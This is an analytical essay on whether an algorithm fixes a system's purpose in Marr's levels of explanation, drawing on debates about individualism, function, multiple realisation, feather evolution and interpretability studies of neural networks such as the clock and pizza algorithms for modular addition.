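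The case belongs to a dispute about individualism, the view that internally identical creatures are psychologically alike, whatever their surroundings. The usual test is Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet like ours except for the chemistry of its "water", where each of us has a molecule-for-molecule duplicate. Egan explains in *Individualism Computation and Perceptual Content* that Tyler Burge and others claim Marr's theory is incompatible with individualism, because the theory classifies perceptual states partly by the creature's environment. By that standard, the seeing and hearing mechanisms differ at the computational level, since one represents boundaries in space and the other features of sound.

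Gabriel Segal defended an individualist reading of Marr. In Burge's example, small shadows normally cause a visual state in one environment, and similar-looking cracks normally cause the same state in another. Burge says that the state represents shadows in the first environment and cracks in the second. Segal says that it has the same broader content in both, covering shadows and cracks alike. Applying Segal's approach to the eye and the ear would require a content that covers both light and sound. That content might be little more than "something changes sharply here", which is close to Egan's purely mathematical description.

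Individualism is weaker than the claim that a mechanism's own algorithm determines what it represents. Individualism concerns whole creatures, and these two creatures are not duplicates, because one has the mechanism connected to eyes and the other to ears. An individualist can therefore let the rest of the body determine what the mechanism represents.

Egan holds that the two mechanisms are the same at the computational level and only the gloss differs. Shagrir and Bechtel would say that the mechanisms share the "what" and differ in the "why". *Content individuation in Marr's theory of vision* also divides Marr's explanation into these two parts, and places his claims about environmental constraints in the "why". Egan's disagreement with Shagrir and Bechtel is partly about what the term "computational level" covers. They can all accept that the mechanisms compute the same function and do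 different jobs. But the term is Marr's, and he called the question of why a system computes its function "the other half of this level of explanation". A reading that leaves out this half makes the algorithm sufficient to fix the computational level by excluding the part that the algorithm might not fix.

The function of McClamrock's carburettor valve also depends on its surroundings. A carburettor mixes air with fuel, and a valve above the fuel jets acts as a choke because restricting the air there makes the mixture richer. Below the jets, the same valve acts as a throttle because it controls how much of the mixture reaches the engine. In McClamrock's computer example, the processor stores the contents of a register at a memory address, and the surrounding program determines what this operation is for. The same operation may set the carry digit from the last addition at one place in the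 program and add a new letter to a line of text at another.

### A register that takes cube roots

If two systems can share a function and differ in purpose, can they also share a purpose and differ in function? Marr's account of the cash register seems to rule this out. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, he calls it a mathematical theorem that his four rules for shopping define addition. But suppose that a register combines prices x and y by taking the cube root of x³ + y³. For items at 3 and 4, it takes the cube root of 27 + 64 = 91 and charges about 4.50. It still obeys all four rules:

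- **Zero.** Combining x with 0 gives the cube root of x³, which is x.
- **Order.** x³ + y³ is the same as y³ + x³.
- **Grouping.** Whichever two of three prices the register combines first, the result is the cube root of x³ + y³ + z³.
- **Refunds.** Combining x with −x gives the cube root of 0, which is 0.

No shop would want this register, because it would charge 2 cents for eight items at 1 cent each. One might object that it also breaks the rule about grouping, because a shopper who pays for the two items separately pays 3 and then 4, or 7 in total, which is not what the register charges for them together. Most shoppers would probably understand the rule this way. But calculating that total means adding the two payments, so the rule, understood this way, relies on addition and can't be used to define it. Marr himself explains the rule as associativity, which the cube-root register satisfies.

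Allowing only whole numbers of cents rules out the cube-root register, but it still allows operations other than addition. A register could change every 1 to 2 and every 2 to 1, do the same with −1 and −2, add the results, and then apply the same swap to the total. This register also obeys the four rules. For two items at 2 cents each, it adds 1 and 1 to get 2, changes that to 1, and charges 1 cent.

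One more rule is enough to fix addition on whole cents: n one-cent items cost n cents. Write ⊕ for whatever operation the register performs. The proof for positive amounts m and n is short:

1. By the new rule, m is the result of combining m ones, and n is the result of combining n ones.
2. So m ⊕ n combines a group of m ones with a group of n ones.
3. By the grouping rule, this equals the result of combining m + n ones in a row.
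4. By the new rule again, that result is m + n.

The zero rule covers amounts of 0. For a refund of n from a larger amount m, the proof so far shows that m = (m − n) ⊕ n. Combining both sides with −n and regrouping gives m ⊕ (−n) = (m − n) ⊕ 0 = m − n. The other cases with refunds work the same way.

The four rules therefore determine the function only when the fifth is added. Shoppers expect the fifth rule to hold as much as the others, so Marr arguably described the register's purpose incompletely. In that case, the purpose does determine addition on whole cents. Purposes that nobody can spell out as rules may not determine a function. For example, "catch insects" does not specify exactly which patterns of light an animal should respond to.

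### Where purposes come from

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing has the function of doing Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of its being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is their function and the noise is a side effect. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this idea in terms of natural selection, so that an organ's function is whatever its ancestors did that caused selection to favour them. The relevant history can also be a choice by a designer or owner, as when a shop has a cash register because its owner wanted something that adds. For an AI system, it can be the system's training.

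In 1975, Robert Cummins defined a part's function as its contribution to whichever capacity of a larger system we want to explain, regardless of how the part came to be there. The heart's function is to pump if we want to explain how blood circulates, but its noise also has a function if we want to explain how doctors can detect a leaking valve with a stethoscope. McClamrock points out that someone who took the heart to be basically a noisemaker would count the resonant frequencies of its chambers among its most important properties.

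On Wright's account, a register that overheats and drops a carry is still for adding, because adding is why it is there. This explains why we call the dropped carry a fault. On Cummins's account, it is harder to explain why a part that no longer makes its contribution should still have that function. But Wright's account has difficulty with new things. If a frog came together by accident, molecule for molecule like an ordinary one, its organs would have no functions, even while it was catching flies, because they would have no history of selection.

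On both accounts, the mechanisms for seeing and hearing have different purposes because they have different histories and contribute to different capacities. The accounts would disagree if a surgeon moved the mechanism from the ear to the eye. Cummins can immediately say that it is for seeing. If function depends on selection, the mechanism is still for hearing, at least at first, even though it now does the work of an eye part. The operation does not change any step of the algorithm, so the algorithm does not fix the purpose on either account.

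### What the frog detects

In the first chapter of *Vision*, Marr says that the frog "detects bugs with its retina". About three hundred pages later, he says that "the frog does not detect flies" and that it really detects small, moving, black spots of about the right size.

The frog's behaviour fits both descriptions. NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes* include passages from a study by Jerome Lettvin, who recorded from fibres in the frog's optic nerve. A frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move, and any small moving object can fool it. One group of fibres did not respond when Lettvin's team waved a large colour photograph of the frog's natural habitat in front of it, but responded strongly when the team used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the photograph. Lettvin was tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", although the object was not a bug.

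The second of Marr's descriptions is the better account of the function computed, because the cells respond in the same way to flies and pellets that produce the same pattern of light on the retina. Marr gives this description while discussing when a pattern in an image implies that a particular thing is present in the environment. He gives the first under the heading "The Purpose of Vision", in a passage about what different animals use their eyes for. Marr did not reconcile the two, but they are consistent if the second gives the "what" and the first gives part of the "why".

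The history of selection supports the view that the frog's detecting cells are for catching bugs, but it does not settle what their signal is about. Where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were usually insects, so selection for responding to such things was also selection for finding food. Millikan emphasises what the rest of the frog needed from the signal. Snapping at a spot helped an ancestor only if the spot was food, so on her view the signal is about food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Neander emphasises what selection favoured the cells themselves for responding to, which is something small, dark and moving. On her view, the cells have detected the pellet correctly and the frog has been unlucky. Both accept that frogs have these cells because the cells helped their ancestors to eat.

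For Cummins, the answer depends on the capacity in question. In a pond frog, the cells contribute to the capacity to catch insects. In a laboratory frog that lives on meat its keeper dangles in front of it, the cells contribute to the capacity to catch that meat. The two frogs' retinas could be identical. On the selection account, the laboratory frog's cells still have the function they inherited, even if the frog never meets an insect.

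### Who chooses the goal

A theorist who describes a system's goal risks reading that goal into the system. One could say that the cube-root register is meant to give large discounts to people who buy many items. Its charge of 2 cents for eight one-cent items would then be a success. With enough freedom to choose the goal, a theorist can make almost any behaviour look like a good way of achieving something.

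The vision scientist B. L. Anderson raises a similar objection to Marr's computational theories. Describing what the brain does in terms of goals attributes purposes to it, and he thinks this requires some account of how natural selection shaped the relevant abilities. Without one, a theorist cannot distinguish the tasks that vision evolved to perform from by-products of its evolution. A Bayesian model treats perception as a rational inference from evidence and prior assumptions. Showing that behaviour is rational according to such a model is not enough, because the model might make a by-product look like a solution to a problem that the visual system never evolved to solve.

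Shagrir and Bechtel share some of this concern. They criticise Marr for identifying tasks in an "almost arm-chair" way, and quote Poggio's claim that the approach needs only general knowledge about the physical world. They think finding the task often requires experiments. Warren and Whang, for instance, varied the width of doorways and showed that the light reaching a person's eyes carries information about whether they can walk through or must turn sideways. A theorist who assumed that vision exists to build a complete picture of the scene might not have looked for this. Shagrir and Bechtel also describe how scientists spent about a hundred years trying to explain animal heat as though it were useful energy. Around 1930 the scientists recognised that it was a waste product, and they soon abandoned the effort.

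These examples show that theorists can be wrong about what a process is for, which would be hard to explain if purposes were whatever theorists said they were. But doorway experiments and measurements of heat mostly concern the present, and Anderson demands historical evidence, which is harder to obtain. If history fixes purposes, his objection is that they are hard to recover. The objection is more damaging to an account like Cummins's, where the theorist's choice of capacity partly determines the function. Even on that account, once a theorist has chosen to explain how frogs catch insects, whether a particular cell contributes is a matter of fact.

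### Counting the surroundings as part of the system

Someone who holds that a system fixes its purpose can reply that we have drawn the system's boundary too tightly. The valve alone doesn't determine whether it is a choke or a throttle, but the whole carburettor does. Similarly, a system that included the shop, its customers and its stock could not be identical to one that included a polling station. On this view, the larger system fixes the purpose, and the twin case works only because it leaves out the parts that sense the surroundings.

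A purpose that depends on the surroundings is indeed fixed by the system and its surroundings together, but this does not restore the claim that the algorithm fixes the purpose. The register's algorithm adds prices, and the shop is not a step or a stored value in it. The shop as a whole does not compute the function that needed explaining either, because it takes in customers and deliveries, and adding prices is only one of the things that happen inside it.

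It is also unclear how far the boundary has to move. Suppose a college trains cashiers in a mock shop, with real shelves and goods and students who play the customers. The register and the shop might be just like those in a supermarket, but the purpose of adding these prices is to give the students practice. The system has to include the college to capture that purpose. On Cummins's account, the boundary can stop at whatever larger system has the capacity we want to explain. If purposes depend on selection, no boundary around the present system is wide enough. The accidental frog could sit in the same pond as an ordinary frog and catch the same flies, and the two would still have different histories.

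Whether the algorithm fixes the computational level therefore depends on the reading:

| What the computational level contains | Does the algorithm fix it? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| What the inputs and outputs represent (standard reading) | No for Burge; yes if one broad content covers both light and sound | For Burge, the creature's environment |
| A mathematical function (Egan) | Yes | Nothing |
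| A sketch of the mechanism (Piccinini and Craver) | Yes, if the sketch covers only the inner workings | Nothing |
| A function and its basis in the environment (Shagrir and Bechtel) | It fixes the function but not the purpose | The surroundings and, if purposes come from selection, the past |

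## Multiple realisation, and the feather and the bird

Someone can add 37 and 58 in columns or by counting up from 37, and the answer is 95 either way. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, meaning that systems that differ at a lower level share a property at a higher one. Since the 1960s it has been the basis of a famous argument that mental states are not brain states. An argument for multiple realisation is not an argument that algorithms leave purposes open. It can seem to be one because both claims make the levels look loosely connected, but multiple realisation is about whether the higher level fixes the lower, and the other claim is about whether the lower level fixes the higher.

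### What Putnam and Fodor argued

In the 1950s and 1960s, philosophers such as U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart held that mental states are identical to brain states. Pain might turn out to be the firing of certain nerve fibres, just as the temperature of a gas turned out to be the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Hilary Putnam argued against this theory in 1967, in a paper reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). He said its defenders have to find a physical and chemical state that every creature in pain is in, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Any extraterrestrials that feel pain would have to be in that state too. Since the theory covers every psychological state, it would be refuted by a single one that two species share but that has a different physical basis in each. Putnam thought hunger in mammals and octopuses was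 probably an example.

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some kind of mental state, such as hunger, can occur in creatures whose brains are in different kinds of physical state.
2. If that kind of mental state were identical to one kind of physical state, every creature in the mental state would be in that physical state.
3. So that kind of mental state is not identical to any one kind of physical state.

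The argument is valid, so the dispute is mostly about its first premise, which is empirical. Putnam admitted that evolution might have arrived at the same physical state many times. He noted that octopus and mammal eyes have almost identical structures that evolved from different kinds of cells. But he thought expecting this for every psychological state was ambitious. A defender of the theory could also join the different brain states with "or" and call the result a single state, but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc.

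Putnam proposed that pain is instead a functional state, which he defined with a table. For every combination of internal state and sensory input, the table gives the probability of each next state and each movement. A creature made of neurons and a machine made of silicon could have the same table. The table resembles a fully specified algorithm, so Putnam had in effect moved pain up from Marr's implementation level to the algorithmic level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes how he later used the same argument against his own theory, saying that systems in different computational states could also share a mental state.

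Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, chose a wider target, the view that every science reduces to physics. Suppose economists have a law that situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂. To reduce it, physicists would need a law that P₁ brings about P₂, together with two "bridge laws", one matching S₁ with P₁ and the other matching S₂ with P₂. Fodor's example is Gresham's law, which is roughly that people spend bad money and hoard good money. His argument runs as follows:

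1. Reducing Gresham's law to physics requires a bridge law that matches monetary exchanges with a natural kind in physics, meaning a kind that appears in physical laws.
2. Monetary exchanges have little in common physically. Some involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque.
3. A physical description that covered them all would be a long list of alternatives, which is very unlikely to be a natural kind in physics.
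4. So Gresham's law very probably does not reduce to physics.

The bridge law would also have to cover every possible form of money, not only those people have used. Fodor thought psychology is in the same position as economics, because the nervous system may achieve one psychological end by many neurological means. He did not claim that his argument was conclusive, since the required matches could turn out to exist.

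Fodor still held that every particular payment and every particular thought is a physical event, a view he called "token physicalism". The encyclopedia illustrates the distinction between types and tokens with the string 1 1 2, which contains two types of numeral but three tokens, or individual numerals. Fodor denied that payment as a type corresponds to a physical type.

### Are the cases genuine?

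Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that the octopus looks like a good example of multiple realisation only because philosophers describe minds coarsely and brains finely. Humans and octopuses are both hungry if hunger is whatever makes an animal seek food. But they seek different foods in different ways, so on a finer description their hunger differs too. Conversely, if we describe brains coarsely, we can identify the same areas in different species. Around 1909 the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann compared 55 species of mammals and gave the same number to areas of the cortex that he thought corresponded. Later researchers distinguished 32 visual areas in macaque monkeys, largely in the hope of understanding human vision. Bechtel and Mundale think that most apparent cases of multiple realisation disappear if we describe minds and brains in the same detail.

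They also ask what purpose comparing the two states serves. Human and octopus hunger might count as the same in a general theory of feeding but as different in a study of how animals choose food. They think philosophers have often called two mental states the same without specifying that purpose.

*Testing Multiple Realizability* replies that their evidence concerns homologous structures, which species inherited from a common ancestor and which we would therefore expect to work in similar ways. A better test would use structures that evolved separately but do similar work. The philosopher Carrie Figdor draws on brain imaging, which shows that different people sometimes use different areas for the same task, and that one person may use different areas on different attempts. She argues that this makes multiple realisation a serious empirical hypothesis even within our own species.

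The objection about grain has less force against Marr's use of multiple realisation. The column method and counting up give the same answer for every pair of whole numbers, so describing their outputs more finely will not reveal a difference. They take different amounts of time, but including time in the output would define a different function. "Hunger" has no comparably exact definition, and it is hard to say which description of a brain matches its grain.

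Lawrence Shapiro raises a different problem with the example of corkscrews. He does not count a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one as two realisations of a corkscrew, because the difference in material is irrelevant to how they remove corks. He thinks defenders of multiple realisation face a dilemma. If two things share the properties that explain what they do, they are the same realisation. If they share few such properties, little of interest will be true of both, so there is not much reason to treat them as one kind. For example, it is true that all mousetraps can catch mice, but this is not a promising scientific law.

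Shapiro and Thomas Polger later set stricter conditions for multiple realisation. Two systems must be "differently the same", meaning that they perform the same function in relevantly different ways and that these differences contribute to the sameness of the function. Polger and Shapiro apply these conditions to an experiment in which researchers redirected signals from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could still see, but less well than ordinary ferrets. Polger and Shapiro conclude that the rewired and ordinary brains do not realise the same visual function.

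Their conditions are hard to apply. In 2012 they denied that camera eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects were a case of multiple realisation, because described coarsely, both seemed to do the same thing in the same way, and described finely, they responded to different ranges of light. In their 2016 book, they revised the conditions and accepted the two kinds of eye as a case. Octopus eyes are also hard to classify. Putnam used them to show how alike separately evolved organs can be, but Mark Couch argues that octopus and primate eyes differ in their pigments, retinas and focusing, and so in what they respond to.

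Ken Aizawa replies to Shapiro's dilemma that differences in the parts can cancel out. In an electric circuit, for example, 10 volts across 5 ohms produces a current of 2 amperes, and so does 20 volts across 10 ohms. The differences in voltage and resistance explain why the currents are exactly the same. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that the conditions would exclude many biological systems that keep working when their parts change. Biologists want to explain how these systems keep working, even if they do not work quite as well afterwards.

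Other critics accept that mental states have many realisations but deny that this refutes the identity theory. David Lewis suggested that pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as different lottery numbers can win in different weeks. Temperature, similarly, is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but something else in a plasma, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. Lewis's reply gives up a single physical state for pain in all creatures, but still identifies pain with a physical state within each kind of creature.

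### The direction of the argument

Either side could win this debate outright without settling whether algorithms fix purposes. Putnam and Fodor argued that a higher-level property does not require one particular kind of lower-level state. They were not trying to show that two physically identical creatures could differ in whether they were hungry.

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, goes further and makes determination part of what multiple realisation means. If a higher-level property P has the possible realisations A₁, A₂ and so on, then on his account anything that has one of them must have P. The mapping from lower to higher level is many-to-one, so we can infer P from any of its realisations but can't tell from P alone which realisation something has.

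Four gas molecules might have kinetic energies of 1, 3, 5 and 7 units, or of 4, 4, 4 and 4. The individual energies fix the mean, but the mean is 4 in both cases, so it does not fix the individual energies. Addition is related to its fully specified methods as the mean is to the individual energies.

In Sober's usage, saying that different algorithms realise the same goal implies that each of them fixes that goal. Many people use "multiple realisation" more loosely, to mean only that different systems share a property. In that sense, it implies neither that an algorithm fixes its goal nor that it doesn't. The LessWrong post on intentions therefore needs a separate argument for its claim that algorithms do not restrict goals, because examples of different algorithms with the same goal can't support it, however many there are.

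To show that a lower level does not fix a higher one, we would need two systems that are alike at the lower level but differ at the higher one. A single system with two higher-level properties is not enough. A cash register might both total a customer's prices and record the day's takings, but if every identical register did both, the register's workings could still fix both facts. Putnam pointed out that one physical system can realise many different tables at once, depending on how we divide its activity into states. This is not enough either, because a perfect copy would realise all the same tables.

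Bechtel and Mundale describe Putnam's claim as many-to-many, meaning that one brain state could also realise different mental states. If it did so in different creatures or at different times, that would be the right kind of evidence, but the octopus example does not show this. Fodor's example of banknotes and cheques comes closer if we add a case of our own. An actor who signs a cheque on stage may move his hand exactly as he would in a shop, but he pays nobody, so the movement does not fix whether a payment takes place. Fodor could answer that the physical facts that make something a payment include facts about the bank, the shop and the people in it. Sober similarly allows for theories on which a person's beliefs depend partly on their past and present surroundings.

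McClamrock gives an example from genetics that does not involve social rules. Identical stretches of DNA in different positions can be different genes, because their effects on the organism depend on the rest of the genetic material. The stretch of DNA alone does not determine its role, just as the same valve can be a choke or a throttle depending on the system around it.

### Understanding flight from feathers

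In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr compares studying perception through neurons alone to "trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". We need aerodynamics to make sense of the structure of feathers and the shapes of wings. Similarly, the wiring of cells in the retina can explain how they respond to light, but not why each responds to a circular patch with an excitatory region and an inhibitory one. To explain that, he thinks, we need the mathematics of filtering an image.

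Marr's claim about feathers is a claim about explanation. A complete description of a feather might fix how air would flow around it at any speed, but we would still need aerodynamics to understand why that shape produces lift. So Marr can be right about feathers even if the lower level fixes everything above it.

His advice about how to do research is more controversial. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, reads the remark as favouritism towards the computational level. He agrees that starting from the problem has sometimes worked. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the brain could locate a sound with delay lines that compare its arrival times at the two ears, long before anyone found such circuits. But Marr's own methods for recognising objects proved to be dead ends, and programs that learn from large collections of images overtook them.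 No theory of navigation had predicted grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around, when neuroscientists discovered them. Pillow concludes that it often makes sense to examine the hardware first. He and Marr disagree about where to look for an explanation, but they could still agree that two identical brains must perform the same computation.

The LessWrong post attributes a somewhat different example to Marr. Someone who had never seen a bird fly would find it very hard to work out what a feather was for, and someone who had only seen birds flying would find it hard to come up with the feather's design. The first half is close to Marr's point that feathers make sense only in the light of aerodynamics. But Marr's point is about how to explain flight, whereas the post's example is about what a person could discover. In this report's terms, the example is about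 recovering one level from another.

The post uses the example to support its claim that the levels underdetermine each other, but the claim does not follow from it. A feather could fix its purpose even if nobody could work the purpose out, just as the program that checks Goldbach's conjecture fixes a function that nobody can identify. Similarly, the difficulty of inventing a feather does not show that there are other ways to fly, although bats and aircraft do.

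In a later comment, the post's author suggests that two otherwise similar birds could have different goals. Unlike the earlier versions, this one concerns whether the algorithm fixes the computational level, because it compares two systems that might differ at that level. But a small difference in the birds' algorithms might explain the difference in their goals, so the example would need birds that run exactly the same algorithm.

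### What real feathers are for

Feathers existed before birds could fly. *Sinosauropteryx*, a small dinosaur with short arms, had a coat of simple filaments that could not have lifted it off the ground. The coat probably kept it warm, and the bands on its tail may have been a signal or camouflage. In 1982 the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for a feature that evolved for one use, or for none, and later took on another. Feathers were among their examples. They reserved "function" for what selection had shaped a feature to do and called a newly acquired use an "effect". So when feathers first helped an animal to fly, flight was an effect, which could become a function as selection reshaped the feathers.

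Someone who had watched only modern birds might therefore get the original purpose of feathers wrong. But feathers changed as their uses did, so their history does not give us two identical feathers with different purposes. The main wing feathers of most flying birds have a narrower vane on the leading edge, and tiny hooks that hold the vane together. Ostriches cannot fly, and their loose plumes lack working hooks. A bird could not fly on wings made only of down, so a feather's structure limits what it could be for.

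Palaeontologists can sometimes work out from fossils what an animal's wings were for. In 2025 Yosef Kiat and colleagues studied *Anchiornis*, a feathered dinosaur that lived about 160 million years ago. Some of its fossils preserve dark spots near the tips of pale wing feathers. The spots on fully grown feathers line up, so a spot out of line marks a feather that was still growing. Birds that depend on flight usually replace their wing feathers in an orderly sequence, which keeps the gaps small and the two wings balanced. The growing feathers of *Anchiornis* followed no such order, so the researchers inferred that it probably could not fly. They had to examine the whole wing and compare it with those of living birds, which suggests that they would have learned much less from a single feather.

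A structure can also gain a use without changing. The black heron flies with its wings, but when it hunts in shallow water it spreads them into an umbrella and looks for fish in the shade. An identical heron would use its wings in both ways, so a clearer example is a goose feather that an archer fixes to an arrow. It may be identical to a feather still on the goose, but it steadies an arrow instead of helping a bird to fly, so the feather's structure does not fix which of these it is for.

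Bats fly with skin stretched between their fingers, and aircraft fly with metal wings. Both are good examples of multiple realisation, because they show that flight does not require feathers. But they don't help us decide whether a feather's structure fixes its purpose. The arrow is useful for that question.

### One mechanism, several tasks

Brains and language models offer better evidence about algorithms than feathers do, since they process information. Early brain researchers often tried to assign each brain area its own function. In the nineteenth century Paul Broca studied a patient who could utter only one syllable, and found damage in part of the left frontal lobe now known as Broca's area. Later studies found that this area is also active when people recognise or imagine actions. In *Neural Reuse* (2010), the philosopher Michael L. Anderson argued that brain areas are usually involved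 in several kinds of task. He reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in eleven domains, including vision, language, memory and mathematics, and found that a typical region of the cortex was active in tasks from nine of them.

Such a region contains millions of neurons, and different circuits within it might serve different tasks. The imaging results therefore show that many tasks use the same region, but not that they use the same algorithm. The rewired ferrets raise a similar problem. Tissue that would have served hearing came to serve vision, but the researchers rerouted the signals early in development, so the tissue may have formed different circuits from those it would have formed for hearing.

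In artificial networks, researchers can examine and change every component. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2024), Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick studied the attention heads of GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019. Attention heads move information from earlier words in a text to later ones. One task was to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The other was to give the colour of one of several objects described in the text. The researchers changed the signals between components and measured the effect on the answer to identify the heads that mattered for each task, and found that about 78% of the heads overlapped.

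They then adjusted four heads in the middle layers so that the model handled the colour task more like the names task. Its accuracy on colours rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This supports the view that the two tasks share a procedure as well as some parts, because a change based on the names task improved performance on the colour task.

It is less clear that the shared heads have two different functions. In both tasks, the model has to copy one item from the text and avoid the others. Described this way, the heads do the same job in both tasks, with names in one and colours in the other. Bechtel and Mundale's point about grain applies here too, because reuse looks more surprising than it is when the tasks are described in fine detail and the heads only coarsely.

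Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses a more specific mechanism. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they approximated the model's workings with more interpretable components called features. One feature helps the model add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59 = 95. It was also active in texts that did not mention addition. In one of them, the model had to supply the year of a journal's thirty-sixth volume. The journal began in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature contributes the final 5 in both cases, although the model is answering an arithmetic question in the first and dating a publication in the second.

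As with the stretch of DNA, we can't tell what role this feature plays until we know what surrounds it. But an exact copy of the whole model would respond to both the sum and the citation just as the original does. Reuse inside a model therefore shows that a component underdetermines its job, but not that the model's complete algorithm underdetermines anything.

To test whether a complete algorithm fixes a system's purpose, we would have to reuse all of it. Suppose that a school uses a model to mark pupils' sums and help them learn, while an accountant uses an identical copy to catch mistakes in invoices. The copies have the same policy, but their shared algorithm does not fix these purposes, any more than the cash register's algorithm fixes whether it is adding prices or votes.

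## How far a task fixes the algorithm that performs it

Adding in columns and counting up give the same totals, so the task of addition does not determine which algorithm performs it. But a task can still tell us something about the algorithm, especially if we also know the time allowed and the equipment, which can rule out many methods in advance. Some recent theorems concern what any agent must have learned if it can reach a wide range of goals.

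### Two algorithms for seeing depth

Marr and Poggio proposed two algorithms, in 1976 and 1979, for matching the images in the two eyes. Both rest on the same computational theory, which requires that each point have only one match and that disparity vary smoothly. The 1976 algorithm is a network with one unit for every possible match. Units inhibit each other if they would give one point two matches, and they support neighbouring units with the same disparity. The network updates its units repeatedly until they settle on a set of matches. The 1979 algorithm filters each image at several scales and matches the zero-crossings at the coarsest scale first. These rough matches then guide eye movements that bring the finer details close enough to match.

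Marr writes in *The Philosophy and the Approach* that mainly behavioural evidence convinced him and Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm. The best evidence that it uses something like their second, from 1979, was also behavioural. Marr explains that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when we push them to their limits or deprive them of information. Bela Julesz had invented pairs of random dot patterns in which a square seems to float in front of its background, although neither pattern alone shows a square. In 1975 he and J. E. Miller added unmatched noise to such patterns. People could still see the depth if the noise was much finer or coarser than the pattern, which we would expect if the brain, like the 1979 algorithm, matches each scale separately.

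### Anderson's mimicry argument

Behaviour can help us choose between two particular algorithms, but the psychologist John R. Anderson, writing about mental imagery in 1978, argued that we cannot determine from behaviour which representation a mind uses. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had asked people whether two drawings showed the same object at different angles or an object and its mirror image. The time people took to answer increased linearly with the angle between the two objects, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. Other psychologists thought the mind stores a shape as a list of statements about its parts.

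Anderson argued that a theorist can compensate for a change of representation by changing the process that works on it. Suppose one cash register stores prices in decimal and adds them in columns. Another stores them in binary, converts them to decimal to add them in columns, and then converts the total back to binary. Anyone who sees only the prices and totals cannot tell the registers apart. The same method works for any two representations whose items correspond one to one.

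Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1979 that psychologists have evidence beyond inputs and outputs. The second register has to convert numbers, so it should take longer, and a fault in its converter would cause errors that the first register never makes. Marr notes that pocket calculators of his day mostly worked directly in decimal to avoid this conversion, while general-purpose computers converted to binary and back.

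A rival theory can sometimes also match the timing. If the mind stores a shape as a list of coordinates, it could rotate the shape one degree at a time, and an 80° turn would then take twice as long as a 40° turn. But the mind could also use coordinates to make a turn of any size in a single calculation, so this theory has to explain why it uses the slow method. Anderson's argument shows that rival theories are always available, but not that they are equally likely.

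### Networks that learn to add

Researchers can look inside a small neural network to see which algorithm it has learned. A popular test is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock face, so that 8 + 6 = 2 when the modulus is 12. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a network trained on this task places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On a clock face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

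*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that similar networks often learn a different method. The "pizza" algorithm also places the numbers around a circle, but it finds the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7. The midpoint of 0 and 2, which also add up to 2, lies in the opposite direction, towards 1. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on this same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the lines divide the face like a pizza.

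The midpoint method has a weakness that adding angles does not. The numbers 4 and 10 also add up to 2, but they are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre of the face, which lies on every line. With a prime modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, though some come close. A network can compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports that networks often run several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel. Networks also switch sharply between the clock and pizza algorithms as their width and attention strength change. The task was the same throughout, so the switch came from the network's design.

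*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks (2025)* argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number from 0 to 11 is fixed by its remainders on division by 3 and by 4. To add 8 and 6, one can therefore work with the remainders separately:

| | Remainder after dividing by 3 | Remainder after dividing by 4 |
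|---|---|---|
| **8** | 2 | 0 |
| **6** | 0 | 2 |
| **Sum** | 2 | 2 |

The only number from 0 to 11 with both of these remainders is 2. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the networks do something similar with approximate groups. In one pizza network, a neuron that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and below it. Other clusters of neurons use different spacings, and the answer is the number consistent with all the clusters.

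If this is right, whether the networks learned one algorithm or two depends on how much detail we count as part of an algorithm. The finding also suggests that the task and this type of network together fix more of the algorithm than the variety of learned methods had implied. It does not show that the task alone fixes this much, because a table of all 59 × 59 sums would also give every correct answer.

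An earlier experiment found large differences between networks trained on the same examples. In 2020 Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and in the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on sentence types that the training data had rarely covered. On pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

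These copies gave different answers, so they computed different functions, unlike two methods of addition, which compute the same one. The examples had not specified the function's output for other kinds of sentence. A finite set of examples therefore restricts an algorithm less than a full statement of the function does.

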